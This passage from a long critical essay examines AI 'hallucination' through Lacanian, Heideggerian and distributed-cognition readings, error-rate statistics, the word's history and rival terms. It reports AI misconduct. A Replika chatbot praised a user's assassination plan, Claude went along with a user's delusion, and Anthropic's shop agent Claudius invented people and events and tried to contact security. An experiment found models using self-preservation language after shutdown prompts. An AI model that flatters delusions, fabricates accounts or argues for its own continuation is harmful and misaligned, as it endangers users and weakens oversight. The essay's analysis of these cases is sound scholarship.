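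Schwartz's experience fits this description. When he asked whether "Varghese" was real, the chatbot reassured him, where a human assistant might have stopped to reconsider. Zupančič concludes that people should worry less about AI becoming a subject than about it failing to become one and surrounding them with endless language that has no point from which to question itself. This argument raises the question of who is responsible for what a chatbot says, but it leaves out the company that sells the chatbot.

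### Whether smarter models hallucinate more

Zupančič finds support for the constitutive view in a May 2025 *New York Times* report. In it, the head of the AI company Vectara claimed that models will always hallucinate. The newspaper also reported that newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, hallucinate more than older ones. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, and o4-mini on 48%. Zupančič infers that the "smarter" AI gets, the more it hallucinates, which would suggest that hallucination is structural.

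The 48% does not support that inference, because o4-mini is the smaller of the two models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying it expected this result because smaller models know less about the world. The figures come from the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which OpenAI published with the models. The only remaining comparison there that could show smarter models doing worse is between o3 and its predecessor o1, which hallucinated on 16% of the questions.

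The full results, which Willison (2025) reproduces, make even that comparison look different, because the newer model, o3, gave more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. It got 59% right, while o1 got 47%. If all these figures are shares of the same questions, o3 also guessed more often, leaving fewer than a tenth of them without a definite answer, while o1 left more than a third.

Later models show the reverse trade. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. The share of correct answers fell only from 24% to 22%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* reports that in typical chats, GPT-5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time when it reasoned first, compared with 22% for o3.

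The improvement was uneven. In OpenAI's own tests, according to AIgazine, 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Vectara's test found almost the same hallucination rate for GPT-4o (1.49%) and GPT-5 (1.4%), according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Still, the record contradicts the claim that hallucination gets worse as models get smarter. It neither proves nor rules out the claim that the rate can never reach zero, and the mathematical arguments about whether it can depend partly on whether a model may abstain.

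Zupančič's philosophical point needs only the claim about zero, so it can stand without her statistics. The abstention figures are still a problem for her, because if the error rate can fall by almost two thirds while the model knows no more than before, much of the hallucination in o4-mini came from what its developers had rewarded and not from the nature of language. Kalai and colleagues in effect offer their own symptomatic reading when they treat confident guesses as a sign of tests that give no credit for abstaining. Their reading has the advantage that someone can check it by changing the tests.

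### Psychosis, foreclosure and the big Other

Marc Heimann and Anne-Friederike Hübener compare the output of language models with Lacan's account of psychosis. Lacan distinguished two ways a mind can shut something out. In repression, the thing keeps a place in the mind, much as someone who has lost their keys knows they are missing and looks for them. In foreclosure, which Lacan thought was the structure of psychosis, the thing never had a place. Nothing marks the gap, so the person covers it with new meanings and holds them with great certainty.

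Heimann and Hübener find the same form in language models. A model learns which words go together, and in their view it cannot represent a lack of knowledge unless its training text happened to state that particular lack. They asked GPT-4 for research on Ridolfo Capo Ferro, a fencing master about whom scholars have published little, and it invented a paper and attributed it to a real scholar. They are comparing structures and do not suggest that a model suffers or experiences anything.

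Lacan's term "foreclosure" describes something missing from a mind, or here from a model, whereas the foreclosure claim is about which questions people ask. Someone could accept either idea and reject the other.

The comparison with psychosis fits the confident tone of a hallucination, but it fits less well when a model abstains on half the questions in a test. Heimann and Hübener can reply that such a model has merely learned another pattern, answering "I don't know" to certain kinds of question. It is hard to tell from a model's outputs what more it would take to represent ignorance. Kalai and colleagues cite research on whether a model's internal activity predicts its errors, which addresses this question more directly.

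Other Lacanians doubt that the model is the right thing to analyse. Black and Johanssen (2025), in *The Subject of AI*, object that Heimann and Hübener leave out what makes a human subject, including early relationships, trauma and being born into a language. None of that applies to a chatbot, so Black and Johanssen study the relation between the chatbot, its developers and its users.

Their main concept is the "big Other", Lacan's name for the authority that people imagine behind language and social rules. Someone who swears at a screen in an empty room is still addressing that authority. ChatGPT's blank text box seems to offer an answer to everything, which makes it easy for people to treat ChatGPT as the big Other, roughly as Schwartz did. Its errors then show that users partly created this authority themselves.

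Black and Johanssen's best example is Liv, a Meta chatbot that described itself as Black and queer. The journalist Karen Attiah asked why it had told another user about its Italian American roots. Liv admitted an inconsistency and said that talking to Attiah had made it reclaim its "actual identity". An engineer would log two incompatible outputs, while Black and Johanssen see a program that gave each user what that user seemed to want, and they ask what its developers believed people wanted. Their question draws attention to Meta's decision to offer a chatbot with an ethnic identity, which an error rate would not measure. Critics who use this method still have to avoid believing the chatbot. Liv also told Attiah that its developers were mostly white men, and that statement is no better as evidence than the one about Italian roots.

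### Heidegger and the claim that models cannot stop

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) draws on Martin Heidegger to reach a similar conclusion. Heidegger argued in the 1920s that people perceive things as already meaningful, rather than perceiving bare objects and then attaching meanings to them. A carpenter encounters a hammer as something for driving nails, and nails as something for building a house that somebody will live in. Heidegger called such a web of purposes a "world". It holds together because people understand events in terms of past and future (temporality), are always in some mood, and find themselves in a time and place they did not choose (thrownness), and because things matter to them (care).

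Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that a language model has a web of relations among words but none of these supports, and they call this web "flat". Suppose a user writes that Aristotle learned from Galileo and asks how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. A model may describe the influence fluently because the two names occur near many of the same words. A person who knows roughly when the two men lived can rule out the influence, because Galileo was born some 1,900 years after Aristotle died.

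Ackermann and Emanuilov also predict that errors will cluster where a sentence depends on time, mood, practical use or historical situation. They propose tests for this, but their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one GPT-4 output for each of seven prompts. In one output, a man who has forgotten his umbrella reaches for sunscreen because the forecast is for heavy rain, which is absurd. In another, John meets Sarah at a station and hands her an assignment she had asked for. Ackermann and Emanuilov find this socially tone-deaf, but a person could easily do it. John is also fictional, so there is no reference truth that could make the sentence a hallucination.

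They also ran an experiment on twelve models, with ten trials in each condition. Ten of the twelve used more self-preservation language when a made-up reasoning history preceded a message about shutting the model down. A reminder that the model has no self reduced such language in most of them. The result shows that models pick up themes from a prompt, but the experiment did not test whether factual errors cluster where Heidegger's work would suggest.

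Ackermann and Emanuilov's strongest claim is that the architecture gives a model no option to abstain, since all it can do is add another token. This is misleading because a model can abstain by adding the tokens for "I don't know", and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer to more than half of the SimpleQA questions. They also describe fine-tuning and search tools as "scaffolding" that can hide the defect but never remove it. If they classify every improvement this way, nothing could count as evidence against their theory.

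### False beliefs that need two parties

Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, looks for the error in the conversation instead of the model. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can spread across a person and their tools. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook that some philosophers regard as part of his memory. Osler imagines that Otto instead uses a chatbot, which lists an invented museum among his favourite places in New York. Otto then goes looking for the museum he "remembers". In her view, the hallucination is the faulty remembering that Otto and the chatbot do together.

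Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also replies to its user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, a companion he had made on the chatbot service Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It called the plan wise and assured him that he was well trained.

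The delusion was Chail's own, and the chatbot, Sarai, confirmed it and helped him elaborate it. Osler argues that people rely on one another to check what is real, for example by asking a partner whether they can hear a ringing too. A chatbot can seem to offer the same check, but it usually takes the user's account as its starting point. When Osler told Claude that her mother was hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, it offered advice on how to get the money.

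We cannot tell from the case what Chail would have done if he had confided in a diary instead of Sarai. Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often do not act on them, and Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement may have made the difference. Even so, her account explains Mata better than the comparison with psychosis does, because Schwartz relied on ChatGPT both for his cases and for the assurance that one of them was real. A test that scored each of ChatGPT's answers separately would record some false statements but not how Schwartz came to rely on them.

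Osler expects better fact-checking to help only partly, because no database records whether someone's mother is hiding money. She also thinks companies are unlikely to discourage intimate conversations, since these build the attachment that brings users back. If she is right, this supports the interest claim, but she offers it only as a prediction.

### Two accurate summaries of one strike

All these readings start from something false or delusional, but an accurate sentence can also be ideological, and seeing how doesn't require psychoanalysis. Osler gives an example from her earlier work on photo software. Apple's program combines pictures from several Christmases into a film with sentimental music. Every picture is genuine, but the family looks more harmonious than it was because nobody photographed the quarrels or the program left them out.

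Suppose that a news agency publishes a long report on a strike at a hospital and that two chatbots summarise it.

- **Disruption summary:** "Nurses at City Hospital began a three-day strike on Monday after rejecting a 4% pay rise. The hospital has postponed 300 operations."
- **Staffing summary:** "Nurses at City Hospital began a three-day strike on Monday over staffing. Each nurse looks after eight patients, and the union wants a limit of five."

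A fact-checker would break each summary into separate claims and look them up in the report. Every claim is there, so both summaries score 100%. Neither contains a hallucination as Liu, Gangal and colleagues define it.

The summaries still leave readers with different ideas of what happened. In the disruption summary, the nurses wanted more money and patients suffered as a result. It omits the staffing dispute, attributes the harm to patients to the strike, and treats the hospital's ordinary working day as the normal state that the strike interrupted. In the staffing summary, the dispute is about that ordinary working day, but this summary also leaves something out, because it doesn't mention that any operations were postponed.

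Both summaries are therefore selective, but only the disruption summary is ideological in the critical sense, because it makes the hospital's staffing levels look natural. One such summary has little effect, but it would matter more if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users routinely treated strikes this way.

Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar at New York University, gives a reason to expect such patterns. In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Jacobin*, he called ChatGPT an "ideology machine". He argued that ideology works largely through familiar packages of words that people use without noticing, and that a model predicting likely words will reproduce the most familiar packages. If most reports of strikes in the training text open with the disruption, so will the model's summaries. This can happen even if the model has no beliefs and its makers didn't plan it. Weatherby also thought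 critics could use a model to examine the make-up of ideology in a way that was not possible before, because it records which words lie close to which others.

Weatherby's account explains how true sentences could carry ideology, but common wording does not always favour the powerful, since unions also write a great deal. Developers can also push a model away from the most common phrasing when they refine it after its first training. The slant of a finished chatbot is therefore partly a company's choice, and critics can ask the company to defend it.

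Zupančič describes an extreme case in which nobody asserts anything. In 2025 Donald Trump shared an AI-generated video of Gaza as a luxury resort. Its makers said it was satire but not necessarily critical of his proposal to redevelop the territory. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct, and viewers need not believe or endorse the video. Zupančič argues that it made the removal of Gaza's population familiar, so that Israeli politicians could later discuss such plans openly without much shock. She may be right about familiarity, but Trump had already announced the idea, so it is hard to say how much the video contributed.

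### Engineers who measure slant

Language model researchers have noticed that accurate text can be slanted, and many try to measure the slant. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) reviews their work. Some researchers give models the questionnaires that help voters choose a party. Others ask a model to answer as a supporter of each party and compare those answers with its default ones. Models have also been asked to rate the credibility of newspapers. One group studied how models summarise news articles on polarising topics and found a consistent lean towards the Democrats. That study resembles the strike example, and it counts against any claim that technical researchers look only at truth and falsity.

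Most of the studies in the review report a mild to strong left-wing lean. Hagendorff also warns that many use poor methods, especially those that give models multiple-choice questions, because the answers can change with the wording. He concludes that the bias must exist because so many papers report it. That inference is weak if the papers share this fault, although one still found the lean after controlling for wording.

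Hagendorff also argues that developers could not avoid a left-wing lean if they tried. They train models to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding hate speech and discrimination, and honest, which means following expert consensus on subjects such as climate and vaccines. He thinks both aims favour the left, while loyalty, authority and tradition, which conservatives value more, are not among the aims. He welcomes this result and criticises researchers who call it a problem. Conservatives will dispute how he describes the two sides, because he relies on average differences between groups of people and governments. But he and the critical theorists agree that "harmless" is not a neutral technical term.

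A left-right scale can also miss what both ends share. *Propaganda is All You Need*, a small self-published study by Kronlund-Drouault (2024), applies the Marxist idea of a dominant ideology, the ruling class's outlook that society takes for neutral truth. On this view, a model that seems politically neutral reflects the outlook of the companies that own it. This need not contradict Hagendorff, since a model can oppose discrimination while taking private ownership for granted. In the strike example, a summary could treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still present eight patients per nurse as normal.

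Kronlund-Drouault's measurements cannot settle the matter. He uses other language models as judges and accepts that they share a standard bias, so he can detect only departures from that bias. An answer that looks neutral then confirms the theory, while a slanted one can be treated as an exception. Measuring slant requires a point of comparison, just as measuring hallucination requires a reference truth, and people disagree more about what counts as neutral than about facts such as docket numbers.

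### What a reading can be tested against

The psychoanalytic readings are harder to check than the studies of slant. Zupančič compares ChatGPT to an unconscious without a subject, while Heimann and Hübener compare it to psychosis. *The Subject of Emergent Misalignment in Superintelligence* (Imran, Lulla and Sappington, 2025) treats hallucinations as signs of a "machinic unconscious" and suggests that future systems may come close to being subjects of desire. Black and Johanssen reject the search for a machine subject altogether. All of them interpret the same kinds of output, and it is hard to think of a further output that would show which is right.

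Literary critics face the same situation with a novel, and they judge a reading by what it helps people notice. The analysis of Liv does well by that standard, because it uses an inconsistency to raise a question about a company's product. But such a reading cannot also serve as evidence of how often models behave as it describes.

One Lacanian paper does produce a testable method. *From "Hallucination" to "Suture"* (Wang, 2025) starts from Lacan's "quilting points", the places where a sentence fixes meanings that would otherwise shift, as buttons hold a mattress's stuffing in place. Wang turns this idea into Anchor-RAG, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents before the model answers. Anchor-RAG hides the important words of a question one at a time and asks the model to guess each one. If someone asks when Apple released its first phone, the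 model might guess Nokia, Samsung or Google in place of "Apple". Because the guesses vary widely, the program treats "Apple" as an anchor, searches for documents about it and gives them to the model.

The method might work, but Wang had not finished the experiments and reports no results. It is also unclear how much Lacan contributes, since an engineer who had never read him could decide to look up the least predictable words. The paper does show that using critical theory does not prevent a writer from treating hallucination as a technical problem. Wang treats it as a defect to fix with better design, and Ackermann and Emanuilov also end by proposing new architectures.

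The most detailed criticism of the whole approach comes from inside critical AI studies, the branch of the humanities that examines these systems. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, accuse their own field of "humanities red teaming". Companies employ red teams to attack their systems and find weaknesses. In the humanities version, a critic asks a model something, gets a silly answer and judges the technology by that one answer. But the same prompt may produce a different answer the next time. Critics who emphasised the extra fingers in AI-generated pictures of hands lost most of their argument when developers fixed the fault.

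Offert and Dhaliwal also object to calling models "black boxes". Engineers build each model from known parts with a long published history, even though nobody can read off its behaviour from its internal numbers. Critics who ignore this history and study only inputs and outputs end up with folk theories, which seem to work but have little to do with how the systems operate. Offert and Dhaliwal don't want the humanities to copy engineers' benchmarks either. They mock experiments that ask people to choose between two small images on a screen and then claim to have proved that machines can make art. They want critics to combine close reading with some grasp of probability, and they believe that the failures of these systems go deeper than a handful of examples can show.

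This criticism applies to Ackermann and Emanuilov's seven outputs and to Zupančič's single conversation about a dream. It applies less to Osler's use of the Chail case, because one case is enough to show that a kind of harm can happen. The claim about strikes is the easiest to test in the way Offert and Dhaliwal recommend. A researcher could have a model summarise several hundred reports of strikes, many times each, and count how often the summaries mention the disruption but omit the workers' reasons. Someone would first have to read a few summaries closely to know what to count.

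## Where the word "hallucination" came from and what it implies

Critics who read chatbots' errors as symptoms read the word "hallucination" the same way. They argue that it makes a faulty product sound like a mind having a lapse, which suits the companies that sell it. Old papers and technical reports can test part of this claim, because they show who used the word first and what for.

### From fingerprints to chatbots

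In 1982 John Tait, at the University of Cambridge, wrote a technical report on programs that summarise English texts. One program, FRUMP, tended to find the story it expected whatever the text said, and Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". He was troubled that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty, and thought it would probably be better for a program to produce no analysis and indicate that it could not process the text. Kalai and colleagues defended the same preference in 2025.

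Joshua Pearson, who teaches science fiction at California State University, went back to Tait's report and several later sources for his essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books. He found that researchers working on images had used "hallucination" for something they wanted. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis described a way of cleaning up fingerprints. Mjolsness first built a neural network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns, and called this stage "hallucination". He then modified the network so that it turned a smudged real print into a similar but clean one.

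Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade did something similar in *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), which describes a program for enlarging low-resolution photographs. The program added pixels that the small picture did not contain, so that the result looked like a face. Baker and Kanade described these pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". The result could be useful, though the sharp face might not closely resemble the person in the photograph.

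The word acquired its negative sense gradually. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) reports that image-captioning researchers began to use it for objects a program described that were not in the picture. In May 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy wrote in a blog post that language models could "hallucinate" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. In 2017 Koehn and Knowles described machine translations that were fluent but unrelated to the original. By 2018 researchers working with Google were calling such translations hallucinations and warned that even rare ones could make users lose trust in a system.

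Programs that summarised documents had the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Durmus, He and Diab, which found that summaries that programs wrote in new words tended to depart from the source, especially when the summaries were more abstract. The 2022 survey that separated intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations defended the borrowed word on the grounds that a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real.

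Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases up to October 2023 and found 333 definitions of AI hallucination, with no agreement among them. Hardly any of the definitions from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 came from outside computer science. Even among papers on translation, one described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant" and another as "fluent but inadequate". By the end of 2023, "hallucinate" was a dictionary word of the year.

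### Klein's charge and Pearson's reply

The writer and activist Naomi Klein, in *AI machines aren’t ‘hallucinating’. But their makers are* (2023), asked why the industry calls these errors "hallucinations" rather than "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". She answered that the word comes from psychology, psychedelics and mysticism, and refers to a mysterious capacity of the human brain. A company that uses it admits its product makes mistakes, but also suggests the product has a mind. In Klein's view, this feeds the industry's "most cherished mythology", that its engineers are bringing a new intelligence to life. She thought the executives who promised that AI would end poverty and solve climate change were the ones hallucinating.

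Pearson, who describes himself as a "melancholic Marxist", liked this argument so much that he suspected himself of confirmation bias. He thought it depended on the unstated assumption that the word caught on because it was good for mystifying the public. The linguist Ben Zimmer had seemed to support this assumption by tracing the word to Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and to the researchers working with Google, but Tait and Mjolsness had used it some thirty years before either. Karpathy's post also came out seven months before OpenAI was founded.

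This history refutes the version of the interest claim in which the industry invented the word to protect itself. It also counts against explaining the word by its usefulness to sellers, since the word first appeared in a report on summarising and a thesis on fingerprints, neither of which involved selling a chatbot.

A narrower version of the claim could still be true, because Klein wrote only that the industry had "settled on" the word, which could mean that companies kept an existing term. Her example is Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who told an interviewer that nobody had yet solved the "hallucination problems". Pichai may have liked how the phrase sounded, or he may have used the word his engineers used. Internal emails or marketing plans might show which, but neither Klein nor Pearson cites any.

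The claim about interests can still rest on the word's effects alone, and Pearson agrees that "hallucination" has been a boon to people who hype AI. Supporting the claim this way requires evidence that people blame the maker less, or trust the product more, when an error is called a "hallucination" than when it is called something else.

### Glosslighting

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* gives the most developed account of how the word "hallucination" could influence listeners without a conspiracy. It calls the mechanism "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker glosslights by using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense. Listeners hear the familiar meaning, but the speaker can fall back on the technical one if challenged. The paper finds the same pattern in "reasoning", "agent" and "alignment".

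In ordinary use, a hallucination is a vivid experience of something that is not there, and may be a sign of illness. A language model has no senses, but readers may still take the word in its everyday meaning in a headline such as "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans", which seems to compare two kinds of mind. If a philosopher objected that models do not perceive anything, Anthropic could answer that it meant only a rate of false statements.

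The paper adds that the word has become the default. Anyone who says that language models hallucinate will be understood, but someone who says that models don't hallucinate will seem to be praising their accuracy, unless the speaker explains that the objection is to the word.

The paper holds researchers responsible for continuing to use a word when they could foresee that it would mislead people, even if they didn't intend to deceive anyone. This is a reasonable standard for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but a harsh one for Mjolsness, who was writing for specialists. The paper doesn't always keep to this standard, since it also describes generating hype "for the accumulation of capital" as the "end-goal" of such language, which implies intention.

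The technical meaning is also inconsistent. The main text describes a fictitious citation as a *likely* sequence given the training data, but the glossary defines hallucination as output that *diverges* from the training data, which is nearly the opposite. If 333 definitions are in circulation, a speaker who is challenged has no single technical sense to rely on. That may make evasion easier, but it also means that some of the confusion is ordinary disorder in a fast-growing field.

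The account also fits "reasoning" better than "hallucination". According to the paper, such words spread because they make research sound new, help products stand out and give journalists a story. But "hallucination" describes a fault, and the paper's other headline, from the *New York Times*, says that AI's hallucinations "Are Getting Worse", which is unlikely to help sell a product. The word might still help a seller by making a fault sound interesting and lifelike, but the paper does not measure this.

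### What the rival words imply

People who dislike "hallucination" have proposed many replacements. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that these bring their own metaphors. The main candidates differ in how they portray the model, its maker and its user.

| Word | The model | The maker | The user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Perceives the world and sometimes loses touch with it | Absent | Meets a mind having a lapse |
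| Confabulation | Has gaps in its memory and fills them sincerely | Absent | Hears an honest but false account |
| Bullshit | Produces text with no concern for whether it is true | Absent, unless the critic means the company | Is somebody to impress |
| Mirage | Has no mind | Absent, since mirages occur naturally | Sees something that is not there and must learn to doubt it |
| Error | Is a mechanism that gave a wrong result | Built the mechanism and could improve it | Receives the wrong result |

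"Confabulation" is a clinical term for telling invented stories that one believes, as some patients with memory disorders do. It is more exact than "hallucination" because it describes producing an account rather than having a perception, but it is just as anthropomorphic, since it credits the model with memory and sincerity. Østergaard and a colleague objected in a psychiatric journal that "hallucination" adds to the stigma of schizophrenia by linking a machine's faults with a symptom of illness. "Confabulation" does little to meet this objection, and Maleki and colleagues note that it has ties to mental illness too. They prefer "fact fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization", though the last of these implies that the model reasons.

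The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Pearson favours the word "bullshit", which he takes from the scientists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, because it applies to everything a chatbot writes, not only its mistakes. It fits *Mata v. Avianca*, where the same program gave Schwartz both real and invented cases. It is also as broad as "hallucination" originally was in image processing, where the term covered every added pixel, including the correct ones.

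Frankfurt's bullshitter, however, has an aim, usually to make an impression. A model might lack concern for truth only in the sense that it has no concerns at all. One could apply the word to the company instead, but that would accuse the people who decided to release the product and would need evidence about them. "Bullshit" may also suit newer models less well, because developers have trained some of them to abstain when an answer is likely to be wrong.

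Anna Mills and Nate Angell proposed "mirage" and explained why on The Tech Humanist Show's *The Mirage of AI Hallucinations* (2025). The word moves the illusion from the machine to the person looking at it. A thirsty traveller sees water in the desert partly because he wants it, just as Schwartz wanted precedents. "Mirage" avoids implying that the model has a mind, but it is a poor choice for anyone who wants to hold companies responsible, because nobody makes a mirage and the traveller is the one who has to be careful. Dobbe's complaint about "unintended harm" applies here too.

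In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that "hallucination" lets developers "off the hook" by shifting blame to a program that has no awareness. He prefers "prediction error", though he also accepts "model confabulation". "Prediction error" isn't quite accurate either, because a model can correctly predict the most likely next word and still write something false.

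Marwala's remedies are better data, algorithms and engineering, so the least anthropomorphic word for the model is also the one that best fits the technical framing. A critic who wants to draw attention to the maker might do better to use "defect", which raises the question of who sold the product, or to drop the noun and write that a company's product invented six court cases.

There is also a case for keeping some special term. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that AI hallucinations are technically and conceptually different from human misinformation. When a newspaper prints something false, people can ask whether the reporter was careless or lying. Neither question makes much sense for a model's output, although people can ask both about the company behind the model.

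### Claudius and the blue blazer

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad. The Brazilian philosopher Lins Costa examines the experiment in *The Ghost in the Grammar* (2026). Anthropic told the model that it was a digital agent, but also that it owned the business, and gave it the name "Claudius", an email address and a physical address. Anthropic also told it that it could pay staff from a company called Andon Labs by the hour to restock the shop. Claudius could search for products, change prices and write emails. The emails never left the test system, and Andon Labs staff played the wholesalers.

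After about a month, on 31 March, Claudius mentioned dealings with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it became what Anthropic described as "quite irked". That evening it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it said it would deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff answered that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to email security. It then noted that the date was 1 April and described a meeting with security at which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was a joke. No such meeting took place, and Claudius went back to running the shop.

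Anthropic treated the false statements as hallucinations and the episode as an identity crisis. The statements fit the usual definition of hallucination, and Lins Costa accepts that they match the causes Kalai and colleagues identified. Anthropic said it did not know what triggered the episode, but mentioned that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive". For example, Claudius had found out that its messages were going through the chat service Slack instead of the email described in its instructions.

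Lins Costa objects that there was no self to have a crisis. She draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought grammar misleads people into adding a doer to every deed. When they say that lightning flashes, for example, they speak as if the lightning were separate from the flash. In her view, Anthropic described a person in the instructions and then took the results as evidence of one.

She calls the output "coherence with incoherence". The instructions described a real business, but the suppliers were actors, so the text the model had to continue already mixed fact with fiction. An address that sounds real but belongs to a cartoon fits that text well. The promise of personal delivery also fits, because the shop was losing money and Andon Labs charged by the hour.

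An engineer could answer that "hallucination" needs no theory of the self. Sarah did not exist, and a customer waiting for a delivery would want to know that, however well she suited the story. Lins Costa's explanation also comes after the event, and it is so flexible that one could probably have called Claudius coherent even if it had given a real address or refused to go on. She admits that part of her reading is speculative. Anthropic could test it by running the shop many times, with and without the invented owner and the false statement about email, and counting how often such episodes occur. If she is right, the remedy would be to give Claudius true and consistent instructions.

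The engineer might add that talk of a persona can be useful without being literally true. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict if we say it "wants" to protect its queen. Lins Costa herself finds such language hard to avoid, writing that the model managed to "stabilize itself", which again presents it as acting. That supports her point about grammar, but it also suggests that careful wording is only a partial remedy.

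### Whether a different word would change anything

Replacing the word "hallucination" would have some immediate, practical effects. Psychiatric patients would no longer share a term with faulty software. Researchers who counted "errors" instead would presumably leave out true statements that a summary adds to its source, and so report lower rates. The larger hope is that a new word would lead people to hold companies responsible, but experiments so far give little support for this.

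Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this kind of wording on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered similar questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages on either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these texts used human terms, describing how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half referred to the mechanisms behind the models. In one question, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system were.

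The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers pooled the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including all three on responsibility. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on blame for developers but was inconclusive on blame for users and the AI.

Another group read articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, they thought worse of its effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading can change some views. But even these articles barely changed how much readers blamed users or developers. Perhaps nothing people read in under an hour changes how they assign blame, in which case the study could not have detected an effect of wording on responsibility. Hou and colleagues also rewrote whole passages, so they did not test the word "hallucination" on its own, and they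 acknowledge that years of exposure might have an effect that one session did not.

A 2024 experiment by Inie and colleagues also found that human-like descriptions did not affect trust overall. But Petersen and Almor, whom Freire and colleagues cite, found that presenting an AI system as an agent or as an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. The role a system is given may matter more than scattered human-like verbs.

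Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more willing to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less willing. If "hallucination" suggests an inner life more than competence, the word could even make people more cautious. But the study was correlational and did not test the effect of the word.

This leaves unproven the version of the interest claim that rests on the word's effect. The word may have shielded companies, but the most direct experiment on such language found no sign of it. No study described here compares an account of a mistake that uses "hallucination" with an account of the same mistake that uses "error" or "defect".

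Correcting people's language also has drawbacks. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, argue that institutions which treat human-like descriptions of AI as a user's mistake are exercising power without justifying it. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, many users protested that their conversations with it had mattered to them, and commentators took the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann think this treatment is hardest on neurodivergent people, who often know perfectly well what they are talking to. They do not deny that chatbots can exploit lonely users. Their subject is relationships with chatbots, not the naming of errors, but their argument applies to anyone who would decide for the public which words to use, including critics who accuse engineers of leaving the public out.

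## What the field's own documents and publication patterns show

A field frames its subject partly through vocabulary, but more through decisions about which harms to study, what counts as evidence and which remedies to consider. Researchers record these decisions in agendas, definitions and conference papers, which allow a fairly direct test of the claim that the field treats hallucination and safety as purely technical problems.

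### An agenda for accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities laid out much of the field's early technical agenda. They first listed concerns about AI's effects on privacy, security, fairness, the economy and war, and wrote that they strongly supported work on most of these. They then turned to "another class of problem", which they called accidents. They defined these as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers give a system the wrong objective, are careless about how it learns or make some other technical mistake.

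"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. Somebody also has to decide which offices get the robot and who pays for the vase. The paper openly leaves those questions to others, which looks more like a division of labour than a denial that they exist.

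In one passage, however, a social question becomes a design problem. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot's side effects matter because they burden other people, and that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". People in an office may well disagree about what they like. The paper suggests ways for the robot to learn what people want, but no procedure for settling the disagreement. Marcuse described the same kind of translation at the Hawthorne works.

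*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, takes three of the five problems in the original *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and matches each to a real case to find what the original categories miss. Those categories sort accidents by where the design process went wrong, so they don't cover a bad decision to buy or release a system.

### Wide and narrow definitions

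Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine how later documents draw the field's boundary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research". The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, gives the risk that powerful AI poses to civilisation as its main reason for existing. A 2021 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks", meaning dangers far in the future and rare but extreme ones.

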